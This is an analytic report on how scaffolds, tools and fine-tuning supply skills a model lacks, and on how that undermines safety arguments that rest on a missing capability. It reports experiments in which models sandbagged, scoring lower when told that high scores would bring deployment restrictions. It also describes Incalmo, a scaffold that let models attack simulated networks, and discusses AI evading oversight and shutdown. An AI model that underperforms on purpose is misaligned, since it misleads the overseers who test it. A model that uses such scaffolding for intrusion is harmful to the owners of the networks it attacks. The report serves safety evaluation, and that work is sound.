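# Scaffolds, Tools and Fine-Tuning as Cheap Repairs to an AI Model's Weakest Capability

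## When safety rests on a skill the model lacks

People who want to know whether an AI model is dangerous usually begin by testing what it can do. If the tests show that it lacks a skill that a harmful project needs, they may conclude that it cannot carry out the project, however good it is at everything else. This is called a weakest-link argument because it relies on the fact that a project fails if any necessary step fails.

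Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a necessary skill is appealing because it only requires showing that the skill is missing. Nobody has to show that the model is weak in general, or that its safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. The argument is vulnerable to later additions to the model. Software that organises its work, a connection to a search engine or a short period of further training may supply the missing skill, sometimes for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. In this report, a repair is any addition to a finished model that supplies a skill it lacked. In much of the research literature, the term is "post-training enhancement".

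### Uneven skills

People who can do hard tasks can usually do easier ones too. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can count. AI models succeed at hard tasks and fail at easier ones often enough that researchers call their abilities "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes the idea from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI assistance improved the work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

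*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a toy example of where such gaps can come from. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, a game of sliding fifteen numbered tiles into order. Every solution started from a random board. The trained model solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards, and in 2,996 of 3,000 tests it played exactly the moves of the algorithm that had produced its training data. But when given a board one move from finished, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also lost from an already solved board, and it had assigned its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of its solution, so the training data most likely contained none. The weakness reflects this gap in the training data, and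 adding some easy boards would presumably fix it.

The largest models have their own gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts recent feats, such as a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, with questions such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Several leading models get the mug question wrong. Across 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers on this test involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped far less than it did on text. The test overrepresents easy tasks that models fail, because each family of questions grew from a prompt that at least one of five models had already failed. The five best models reached 100% when several attempts counted, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, on repeated runs and on close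 variants of the same question. A model that fails occasionally has the skill but is unreliable at it, and a user who can check the answers and run the model again may need no other repair.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the weakest-link argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harmful project needs skills A, B and C.
2. The model lacks C.
3. Nothing available to the people or systems concerned supplies C.
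4. So the project fails.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make roughly this argument about loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Loss of control means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Such a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans unaided and keep running despite attempts to shut it down, all in combination and outside the laboratory. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged this to be beyond current systems. For instance, agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

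That last item is a good example of a C, and almost any adult with an identity card could do it for the system. Bengio and colleagues do not base their judgement on it alone. They refer to current *systems*, so their judgement already covers the tools and software that people had attached to models by then, but it cannot cover any attached later.

Premise 3 often goes unstated. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) often rest on the premise that if a model does not show a capability in tests, it probably cannot use that capability to cause harm. This moves from line 2 to line 4 without considering what might be added to the model between the test and the harm. The same reasoning would imply that a merchant who speaks no Portuguese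 cannot do business in Lisbon, even though the merchant could hire an interpreter.

People prefer to leave premise 3 out because it is harder to support than premise 2. A tester can gather evidence for premise 2 by running the model on tasks that call for C, but premise 3 covers every program, service and training method within somebody's reach, including those that nobody has written yet. Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests can only set a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a test may pass it after more training, with better software or when used in a new way.

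Taken at full strength, this objection would defeat every weakest-link argument, so it probably proves too much. Premise 3 claims only that nothing available to certain parties will supply C, and what is available to them depends on the time and money it takes. Barnett and Thiergart allow that, where the worry is human misuse, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, though they doubt that current testing meets even that standard. The safety margin, which is the distance between what a model can do now and what would be dangerous, can therefore be measured by the time and money needed to close it. Premise 3 holds against nearly everyone if supplying C takes a new training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. But if an afternoon and a free program are enough, premise 3 is false and the argument fails, even though the model itself lacks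 C.

### Kinds of repair

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Most repairs change the system and leave the model unchanged.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The scaffold manages the steps, stores notes, passes requests to other programs and sometimes runs several copies of the model as sub-agents. When an agent plans a holiday, for example, the model proposes the next booking, while the scaffold keeps a list of earlier bookings and includes it in the model's input at every step.

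A tool is an outside program or service that the model can call, such as a forecasting service that a chat assistant uses to get tomorrow's weather. Retrieval means fetching text from outside and placing it in the model's input, so the model doesn't need to have learned it. For example, a shop's chatbot can quote a returns policy written after the model was trained, because software pastes the policy in before the customer's question.

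A small fine-tune does change the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and a fine-tune is small if it uses a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on a few hundred old letters so that new drafts follow the house style. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, by any of these means or just by giving it better instructions. A simple example is asking the model to show its working for a sum as well as the answer.

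*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) applies "scaffolding" to nearly everything that enhances a model from outside, including tools, memory and feedback from other models. The narrower sense is more useful for working out which addition improved the model's performance. The paper also gives the example of a model that can add, and that will multiply if its prompt explains and demonstrates at length how to build multiplication out of additions. It is unclear whether such a prompt elicits a skill or teaches one, and Anwar and colleagues want a theory that could distinguish the two. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone studying what models learn in training, but it hardly matters to the weakest-link argument, because C is available either way.

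### Cannot and will not

A model can also fail at a task because its developer trained it to refuse. A commercial chatbot that writes excellent emails may decline to write a fraudulent one. A test score does not show whether the model lacked the skill or refused to use it. Anwar and colleagues point out that safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, so a model that refuses tasks on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is scored as if it lacked the ability. A model may also have the skill but misread what the tester wanted.

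A model can also sandbag, which means performing below its ability on a test. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. Such a low score is no better evidence for premise 2 than a refusal is.

The weakest-link argument applies only to tasks a model is unable to do. Getting a model to do what it would normally refuse is a different problem, called jailbreaking when it is done with cleverly written prompts. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish capability from propensity. For loss of control, they argue, a system would need both the relevant abilities and a tendency to use them against human intentions. Fine-tuning experiments can mix up the two problems, since further training can remove refusals and teach new material in the same run. A jump in the score afterwards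 is evidence of a repair only if the model failed beforehand because it lacked the skill.

### Who applies the repair

Whether premise 3 is true depends on whose resources it covers. The developer has the most, including the computing power to change the model's parameters, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the model does. It also routinely repairs its models. Bengio and colleagues describe developers improving systems after release by fine-tuning them further and connecting them to databases of recent facts. The product on sale six months after launch may therefore be more capable than the one tested on launch day.

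Outside users typically reach a leading model over the internet. They can write a scaffold, attach tools and supply documents, but they cannot change the parameters unless the company offers fine-tuning as a service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and change the parameters, and the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. Barnett and Thiergart observe that attackers are then in essentially the same position as testers. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but might not match a state with specialists and money. Testers inside a company do have an advantage, unless someone steals the parameters, because they can use versions of the model without safety training and are free to fine-tune for dangerous skills.

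The least familiar possibility is that the AI system supplies the missing skill itself. A model that can write programs can write its own tools, and an agent can hand part of a task to another agent. Models also learn skills from the text they are processing, which researchers call in-context learning. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system partly competent at several parts of a dangerous task might acquire the rest this way, and that testers have no good method of predicting when. They argue that if a system can learn new skills by itself, people should stop thinking of it as having a fixed set of capabilities.

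This also raises the standard for testing. To guard against human misuse, testers need to find the abilities that people could draw out of the model. A system acting against its developer's intentions might use abilities that no person had managed to draw out. Its access and permissions still limit what it can do, as Bengio and colleagues stress. A customer service chatbot, for example, lacks the opportunities that access to cloud computing would give it. Such restrictions can support premise 3 where a test of the model alone cannot.

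### A model with a calculator

The glossary in Bengio and colleagues' review illustrates scaffolding with a model that gets a calculator to improve its mathematics. This is still the plainest example of a repair, though it is a little out of date about what models find hard. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on addition, one of the tasks that economists use to measure human effort.

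Suppose a model that is poor at arithmetic has to prepare a small shop's yearly accounts. The work needs three skills: reading the receipts, sorting them into categories and adding up long columns of figures. The model reads and sorts the receipts well, but its totals are wrong, so the books never balance and a tester reports that it cannot keep accounts.

Somebody now connects a calculator to the model through a scaffold that instructs the model how to request a calculation. When the model writes a request, the scaffold pauses it, runs the calculator and inserts the result into the text before the model continues. The model has to make the request at the right moment and copy the right figures into it, which is much closer to reading and sorting than to arithmetic. The books now balance, but the model's parameters haven't changed, and it will still fail the arithmetic test if the tester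 repeats it on the model alone. Premise 3 was therefore false, even though premise 2 is still true.

The developer could ship the calculator with the product, or the shopkeeper's nephew could write the few lines of code that connect it. The model could also write a short script to add the column, if it can program and the system lets it run the script.

The calculator doesn't help with the other steps. If the model misreads a faded 3 as an 8, the calculator will add the 8 and the total will be wrong. *Artificial Effort* found that models were weak at visual search, even in tasks as simple as counting zeros, and Kelly and colleagues found most of the models' errors in the same area.

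## How one repaired skill changes the outcome of a whole project

A calculator's effect on the shop's accounts depends on how reading, sorting and adding combine. If one wrong total makes the books useless, the calculator makes them usable. If the shopkeeper can use each correct entry on its own, the books were already fairly good and the calculator only improves them somewhat. The weakest-link argument rests on something like the first case, usually without a formula. A formula would let us calculate how much protection a missing skill gives and how much of it a single repair removes.

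### Minimum, product and average

Under the minimum rule, a project does only as well as its worst part. This fits work that must pass through every stage, where each stage has a maximum speed. If one machine in a bottling plant fills 1,000 bottles an hour and the next can cap only 200, the plant produces 200 an hour. The blog post *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) gives the example of a car, where the parts that cannot cope with 300 miles an hour limit its speed even if other parts can. Economists often soften the rule so that tasks can partly substitute for one another. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this softer version to the US economy. Even if every other task had unlimited output, total output could not exceed that of the scarcest task.

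The product rule fits projects whose steps either work or fail, where any failure spoils the result. Its classic statement is Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer gives each worker a skill level q, the share of the product's full value that survives the worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Leaving out machinery, the expected output of n tasks is

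output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Extra workers cannot make up for poor ones, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. Many ordinary jobs are like this. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, mentions the cook who follows most of a recipe and the drummer who is mostly on the beat.

An average is a good measure of work whose parts are valuable separately, such as translating a stack of unrelated letters, where one bad translation doesn't make the others worse. Summary scores for AI models are often averages, even when the abilities they cover depend on one another.

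The rule for combining ability scores can greatly change a model's overall score. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) combined ten ability scores that other researchers had given GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, in several ways. The average was 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, was 16%. The minimum was 0% because the model scored 0% for storing long-term memories. (One zero would normally make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.) Raising the memory score to 30% would add three points to the average but 30 points to the minimum.

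Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have the same problem, because they add up the tasks in a job that AI could do. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude that such sums overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. They argue that the effect depends on where the bottlenecks are. A harmful project in which every step must succeed comes closest to following the product rule, so that is the rule to examine in detail.

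### One missing skill

Suppose a project has four steps. A model succeeds at each of the first three with probability 0.9 and at the fourth with probability 0.05. A tool then raises the fourth probability to 0.8. The table shows the effect under each rule for this project and for a second project with two weak steps.

| Chance of success at each step | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
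| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 (one repair) | 0.80 | 0.583 | 0.88 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.49 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 (one repair) | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.68 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 (two repairs) | 0.80 | 0.518 | 0.85 |

Under the product rule, the repair makes the first project sixteen times more likely to succeed. The factor is 0.8 divided by 0.05, so it doesn't depend on the other three numbers. Under the average, the score rises by only about a quarter, but the score before the repair was 0.69, which already looks like a fairly capable model, so the missing skill was never reassuring under that rule. Anyone who is reassured by a missing skill is therefore relying on the product rule, and must also accept that repairing the skill can greatly raise the chance of success.

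Improving the other skills has hardly any effect. Making the first three steps perfect would raise the chance of success only from 0.036 to 0.05. Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in economic history. They estimate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the machines improving as fast as they did. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when.

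The product rule also implies that a repair helps most when a model is already good at the other steps. The repair adds 0.75 (the improvement in the fourth step) times the product of the other three, which is 55 percentage points if each of those is at 0.9 but only 9 if each is at 0.5. Kremer used this to explain why firms with excellent staff in every other position bid the most for an excellent person in the last one, and wrote that bottlenecks create "high returns to the missing skills". By the same reasoning, supplying C is most worthwhile for a model that is very good at everything else. Anyone making a weakest-link argument about the strongest models therefore needs the most evidence that C will stay missing.

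### The safety margin as a price

The safety margin can now have an exact definition. It is the cost of the cheapest set of repairs that lifts the project's chance of success over a danger threshold:

margin = the lowest cost(R) among all sets of repairs R for which P(R) ≥ T

P(R) is the chance of success after the repairs, and T is the threshold. Cost covers time, money, expertise and computing power, and depends on who makes the repairs.

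The first project's starting chance of 0.036 is far below a threshold of 0.5, but one repair is enough to reach it. If the missing skill is arithmetic, a free calculator closes the gap and the margin is close to zero. The margin might be large with the same four numbers if the fourth step needs a rare laboratory skill. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot establish the margin. Someone also has to estimate what the repairs would cost, as researchers have begun to do for knowledge that developers left out of training. The threshold is also a judgement, and 0.5 would be far too high for a project that could kill many people.

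The margin is defined by the cheapest set of repairs, so blocking one route raises it only to the cost of the next cheapest. Kremer mentions that McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so the company arranged its own beef production. That presumably cost far more than importing, but the restaurants still got their beef. Repairs that somebody has already paid for add nothing to the margin, which matters because research and harmful projects share many skills.

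### When two skills are missing

In the second project, the chance of success starts at 0.004. One repair raises it to 0.065, and both raise it to 0.518. Reaching a threshold of 0.5 therefore takes both repairs, so the margin is their combined cost, unless a single addition supplies both skills. The second missing skill makes the starting chance of success nine times lower, but it adds much protection only if it is expensive to supply, because otherwise the margin hardly changes.

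The first repair adds 6 percentage points and the second adds 45. Someone who tried each repair separately would see little benefit and might conclude that neither was worth having. Firms face the same problem. Gans and Goldfarb show that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm may have to adopt several changes at once even if the technology improves smoothly. Testers who want to measure a margin also have to try repairs in combination.

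After both repairs, the remaining skills limit the project's success rate. Even with two perfect tools, the project would succeed only 81% of the time, because two other steps each succeed 90% of the time. This effect is why some economists expect AI to speed up growth only gradually. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would raise total output only modestly. In an illustrative calculation reported by Conversable Economist, the economist Charles Jones finds that replacing all mental work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a more extreme one, growth explodes around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

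The weakest-link argument is more convincing for an economy than for most harmful projects. An economy has a vast number of tasks, including many that depend on land, natural resources and politics, so repairs keep running into new limits. In a project with only four steps, a few repairs can fix every weak step.

### Steps that affect one another

Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent. In practice, one bad instruction may spoil every step. Multiplying the steps' success rates still gives the project's exact chance of success if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*, but testers often measure skills one at a time.

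The repair raises the first project's chance of success at least tenfold however the steps depend on one another, provided the four probabilities hold in the project itself. Before the repair, the project cannot succeed more often than its weakest step, so its chance is at most 0.05. After the repair, the four steps' chances of failure are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5. Even if no two failures coincide, the project succeeds at least half the time.

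They may not hold if early mistakes make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list pairing common words with numbers, then named one word per turn, whose number the model had to add to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, Qwen3-32B, the best in the main comparison, had made an error in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted more mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. This effect widens the margin, because multiplying separate test scores then overstates what the model can do. However, models that reason at length before answering did not show it, so this extra margin had largely disappeared from leading models by 2025.

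Dependence can also narrow the margin when a person does part of the work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and so takes more care over strategy. If repairing the fourth step freed enough of a person's attention to raise the chance of success on each of the other three from 0.9 to 0.95, the project would succeed 69% of the time instead of 58%.

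### Skills that are hard to separate

It is often unclear what counts as one skill. Kremer notes that a waiter's job can be treated as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment) with a q of about 0.99 each. The product is the same either way, but splitting the job raises the lowest q from 0.97 to about 0.99. A tester who divides a project finely enough may therefore find no weak step.

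A missing skill is easy to hand to a tool or a person when the work needs it in one place, but harder when the work needs it throughout. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show why in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their theory, a firm divides a sequence of steps between people and AI, and a person checks the AI's work only at the end of each unbroken run of AI steps. In their example, AI does two steps well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both and one check covers them. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare preparing a lecture, where the steps that suit AI come together, with tutoring, where they are mixed in with a student's replies.

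Inseparable skills can widen the margin, because work that moves back and forth needs more checking, but they narrow it when several steps share one underlying weakness. A single repair to memory, for instance, might improve every later step of a long project.

### Imperfect repairs and handover errors

The repair in the example is already imperfect, since its success rate of 0.8 is lower than that of the model's other skills. Suppose the tool reaches only 0.4, and that handing the work to it and getting the work back each fail one time in ten. The chance of success is then 0.9³ × 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.24. That is six times the original figure but still below the threshold of 0.5, so the margin now includes the price of a better tool or a more reliable handover.

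Handover errors widen the margin by which a tool must outperform the model, but they rarely cancel the benefit of repairing a very weak skill. If the model completes a step 5% of the time, any tool that succeeds more often than that, handovers included, is an improvement. But when the model already completes a step 90% of the time, adding a tool would make the result worse, because even a perfect tool would succeed only 81% of the time with the same handovers.

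Handovers also take time, which can change the cheapest way to divide a job. The earlier version of Demirer and colleagues' paper gives an example with three tasks. Without handover time, the cheapest arrangement is to give each task to a different specialist, which costs 9 units. With handover time, that arrangement costs 18.5 units, while giving the first two tasks to one person costs 18.

### Failed steps and second attempts

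Being able to retry usually reduces the benefit of repairing a skill more than any other complication does. If someone can recognise a success and retry freely, a step that works 5% of the time has an 81% chance of working at least once in 32 attempts, so in this case retrying helps as much as the tool did.

Demirer and colleagues account for retries in their theory by dividing the cost of one attempt by the product of the steps' success rates. In one example, AI succeeds at three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, so a whole attempt works about one time in four. The firm does best to have AI do all three steps and retry until the result passes, at a cost of 15.6. Assigning each step separately to the person or the AI, whichever is cheaper, would cost 35.4. The firm can tolerate a step that fails 70% of the time because checking the final result is cheap.

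Checking along the way saves more work. Kremer describes how Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. In the first four-step project, somebody who learns the result only at the end and starts over after each failure will need about 110 step attempts on average, compared with about 23 for somebody who can check and repeat each step separately.

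Retrying fails if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, and models are not always good judges of their own work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Retrying also fails if the model can handle only one kind of case in twenty, or if the first failure ends the project, as when a failed identity check may lock the account.

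### Harm that needs only one step, or has several routes

The product rule assumes that every step must succeed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link of a chain can be enough to break it. A model with superhuman programming skill might do great harm by helping somebody hack the financial system, even if it were poor at everything else, because the hack would not require those other skills.

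A project may also have more than one way to succeed. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an economic theory of why some countries are so much richer than others, distinguishes inputs that production needs all of from consumer goods that can replace one another. Weak links limit production when every input is needed, while the best producers matter most when goods can replace one another. Several plans that would cause the same harm are like the consumer goods, so the safety margin is the effort needed for the easiest repair that would make any one of them work. A skill missing from one plan adds no margin if another plan can do without it.

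### Narrowly failing every step

Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four steps, each with a pass mark of 0.6, and the model succeeds at each step half the time. The product of its four success rates is 0.063, which is higher than the 0.036 of the model in the first project, even though failing all four tests makes it look safer than that model, which failed only one.

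This model may also be easier to repair. Clearer instructions, an extra attempt at each step or in-context learning could improve all four skills together. If the chance of success at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of completing the whole project rises more than sixfold, from 0.06 to 0.41, because the gains at the four steps multiply.

The effect is larger in longer projects. If a model succeeds at every step with probability p and cannot correct mistakes, Sinha and colleagues calculate that it has an even chance of finishing a project of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. Halving a 1% error rate doubles the length of project the model can manage, but would barely change its score on a single-step test.

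Under many safety policies, developers expect a milder "precursor" ability to appear before the dangerous one, leaving them time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better elicitation could raise both abilities at once. This is particularly likely for a model that narrowly fails every test, but pass-or-fail results do not distinguish such a model from one that fails badly. Testers would have to publish the success rate for each step to show whether it was 0.5 or 0.05.

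## How agent scaffolds make up for missing skills

A scaffold can help a model that narrowly fails every step, because it controls what the model reads before each step and what happens to its output afterwards. Some scaffolds also replace the model with ordinary code for whole steps.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between calls. A scaffold turns it into an agent by calling it repeatedly. Suppose the goal is to find out why a library's software charges the wrong fines. The scaffold gives the model the goal, instructions, a list of possible actions and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with an action, such as a request to open the file that calculates fines. The scaffold extracts the request, checks that the rules permit it and runs it. It then adds the result (the file's contents) to the record and calls the model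 again. The model may then propose a correction, and then a test of it. The loop ends when the model replies that the work is finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

Even this bare loop is a repair, because a model that writes a program in one go cannot check whether it runs. In the loop, the model receives any error message and can use it to try again.

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all built for programming. They divide each into the same seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety checks, the management of sub-agents, and ways for users to add features. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is a command line, it has no sub-agents, and it keeps the whole history in the model's input. Claude Code, one of the larger agents,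 has 43 tools and sub-agents that can start further sub-agents. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size. The developers reported these scores themselves, using different models at different dates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a simple loop is enough for much programming work and that an extra part helps only if it makes up for a weakness the model has.

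### What the added parts are for

A scaffold makes up for a model's forgetting by keeping notes outside the model. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) tested two kinds of notes with an agent that does simulated household chores through text commands. One kind described the stages that successful runs go through, and the other helped the agent avoid actions that were impossible at that moment. The agent completed 94.8% of the chores with both kinds, 90.3% without the notes on stages, and 85.8% without the notes on impossible actions. Removing the notes on stages also lengthened the average run from about 15 steps to 20. In *M-Plan* (2026), a planning agent built on Qwen3-32B did substantially worse when it could no longer look up similar past problems.

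A planner helps a model that is poor at breaking a goal into parts. In *Soteria* (2026), an agent handling airline customer service writes a plan, and a program checks it before the agent acts. Splitting plans into sub-plans made them shorter, and 65 of them passed the check instead of 38. A run counts as a success only if the agent breaks no rules. With GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, the success rate was 44% with an unchecked plan, 46% with the check and 50% with sub-plans. Adding a monitor that enforces the rules while the agent works raised it to 60%. With a Gemini model from Google, the rate rose from 32% to 62%, but little of this came from better planning. If rule-breaking is ignored, sub-plans raised the share of finished tasks from 56% to 62% and the monitor did not raise it further, so most of the gain came from preventing violations.

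When a model chooses unreliably, a scaffold can ask for several answers and pick one by a vote or with a rater, which may be a test program or another call to a model. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 70% of the time. If three attempts are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But a model that is right only 40% of the time drops to 35%, because voting favours the answer the model gives most often. A perfect rater, which picks the right answer whenever it appears among the three, would raise the two models to 97% and 78%. Voting on such questions therefore helps only when the model is already right more often than not, so a scaffold needs a good rater to make up for a missing skill.

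Sub-agents make up for faulty execution. The main model hands a step to another copy of itself, a different model or a conventional program, which works from its own instructions and reports only the outcome. This also keeps the details of the step out of the main model's input, where they might obscure something important. For the same reason, the scaffold may also manage context on long tasks by summarising old entries, deleting them or moving them to a database the model can query.

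Scaffolds tend to accumulate parts that make up for missing skills. *EvoAgent* (2026) recounts the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's advice that whenever an agent makes a mistake, the engineer should build a lasting fix outside the model, such as a new tool or a change to the agent's instruction file.

### Incalmo: the same model with a different scaffold

The clearest example of a scaffold supplying a missing skill comes from computer security. Organisations hire "red teams" to attack their own networks and find the gaps before criminals do. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers to test whether language models could do this unaided. Reaching anything valuable in these networks takes a chain of steps across several machines. Each system had five attempts per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt, and succeeded in a network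 if it reached at least one valuable target in any attempt.

The best of the earlier systems ran Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, in a plain loop with a command line and instructions written with the help of a security expert. It succeeded in only 3 of the 40 networks. To find out why, Singer and colleagues compared the system's logs from ten of the networks with solutions they had worked out by hand. The system had correctly carried out only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the network and the model.

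Faulty execution was a large part of the problem. The model often chose a sensible task but got the detailed commands wrong, and one such mistake could block every step that depended on it. In addition, between 47% and 90% of the system's actions were irrelevant to the goal. Its record also filled up with clutter. In one run, 108 commands left the model with 54,000 tokens (fragments of words) to read at every step, and a single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file names. Singer and colleagues think such long inputs made it hard for the models to keep track of a plan, so they may have caused some of what looked like poor planning.

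The researchers' own system, Incalmo, separates planning from execution. The model plans in terms of five broad tasks, and a "task agent" turns each one into detailed commands. In the main experiment, the task agents are ordinary code that follows established practice among security professionals. A database stores what the system has learned about the network, and another service works out what the system could try next. The model can query either one for a specific fact, so it doesn't have to reread everything at every step.

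With Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five attempts. It reached every valuable target in 9 networks, while the plain loop never reached more than 24% of the targets in any network. Successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Singer and colleagues then changed one thing at a time on the ten networks. They tried ten models as planners, and each succeeded in at least six networks. With Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, Incalmo retrieved 25 databases from a network based on the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, where Sonnet 4 in the plain loop had retrieved a single file. When they removed the five broad tasks but kept the database and the advice service, all ten models failed in all ten networks. Hiding those two services from the planner did less damage, reducing the number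 of networks in which it succeeded by between one and five. When Sonnet 3.5 both planned the work and replaced all five task agents, it failed in all three networks they tested, although it could replace some of the agents one at a time and still succeed.

The models could therefore plan well enough once somebody had defined the tasks for them. Code that people had written made up for the skill the models still lacked, as the calculator did for the shopkeeper, and made the project feasible. The $15 excludes the labour of writing about 8,000 lines of code, but Singer and colleagues released the code for defenders to use, so later users don't have to repeat that work.

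The test networks were easier to attack than real ones in that nobody was defending them and they contained only publicly known flaws. In June 2025, Anthropic cautioned that Incalmo's developers had built some of an earlier version's tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. The increase from 3 to 37 is good evidence that a scaffold can add a lot to a fixed model, but Incalmo would presumably do worse against a defended company network.

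### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Experts wrote Incalmo's code, and their time is expensive. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger models could write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a typical puzzle, someone leaves a key in a drawer and goes out, a flatmate moves it, and the model must say where the owner will look first. Harder puzzles ask what one person thinks another person thinks. A builder model received 195 questions with answers and could write any software around the weaker target model. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions, which the builder had not seen.

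Of the 72 runs, 57 targeted GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.488 without a scaffold. With one it averaged 0.763, a gain of 0.275, and all 57 scaffolds improved its score. The best reached 0.912, compared with 0.619 for the full-sized GPT-5.4 without a scaffold and 0.939 for a scaffold designed by people. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22. So a model that is weak at a task may be able to write a scaffold that makes up for much of the weakness, if it has some worked examples to learn from.

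Scaffolds tended to score higher the more questions they answered with fixed code, and most of the gain didn't come from better reasoning by the target model. In one run by Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, code and fixed rules answered practically every question, and the score was 0.879. This worked because many of the questions follow templates. Code answered about 94% of the questions on average on the most regular of the four benchmarks, compared with 36% on the least regular, where people talk freely and the rules are harder to write down. Even the best scaffolds had trouble with deeply nested beliefs. Their accuracy fell from 99.9% on questions with no nesting to 70% on those with four levels.

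Stronger target models gained less. Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini-3.5-flash, a Google model that was already good at three of the four benchmarks. The table shows their average results, and its last row is calculated from the other rows.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a scaffold | 0.488 | 0.761 |
| Average score with a scaffold | 0.750 | 0.871 |
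| Gain | 0.262 | 0.110 |
| Share of errors removed, net | 51% | 46% |

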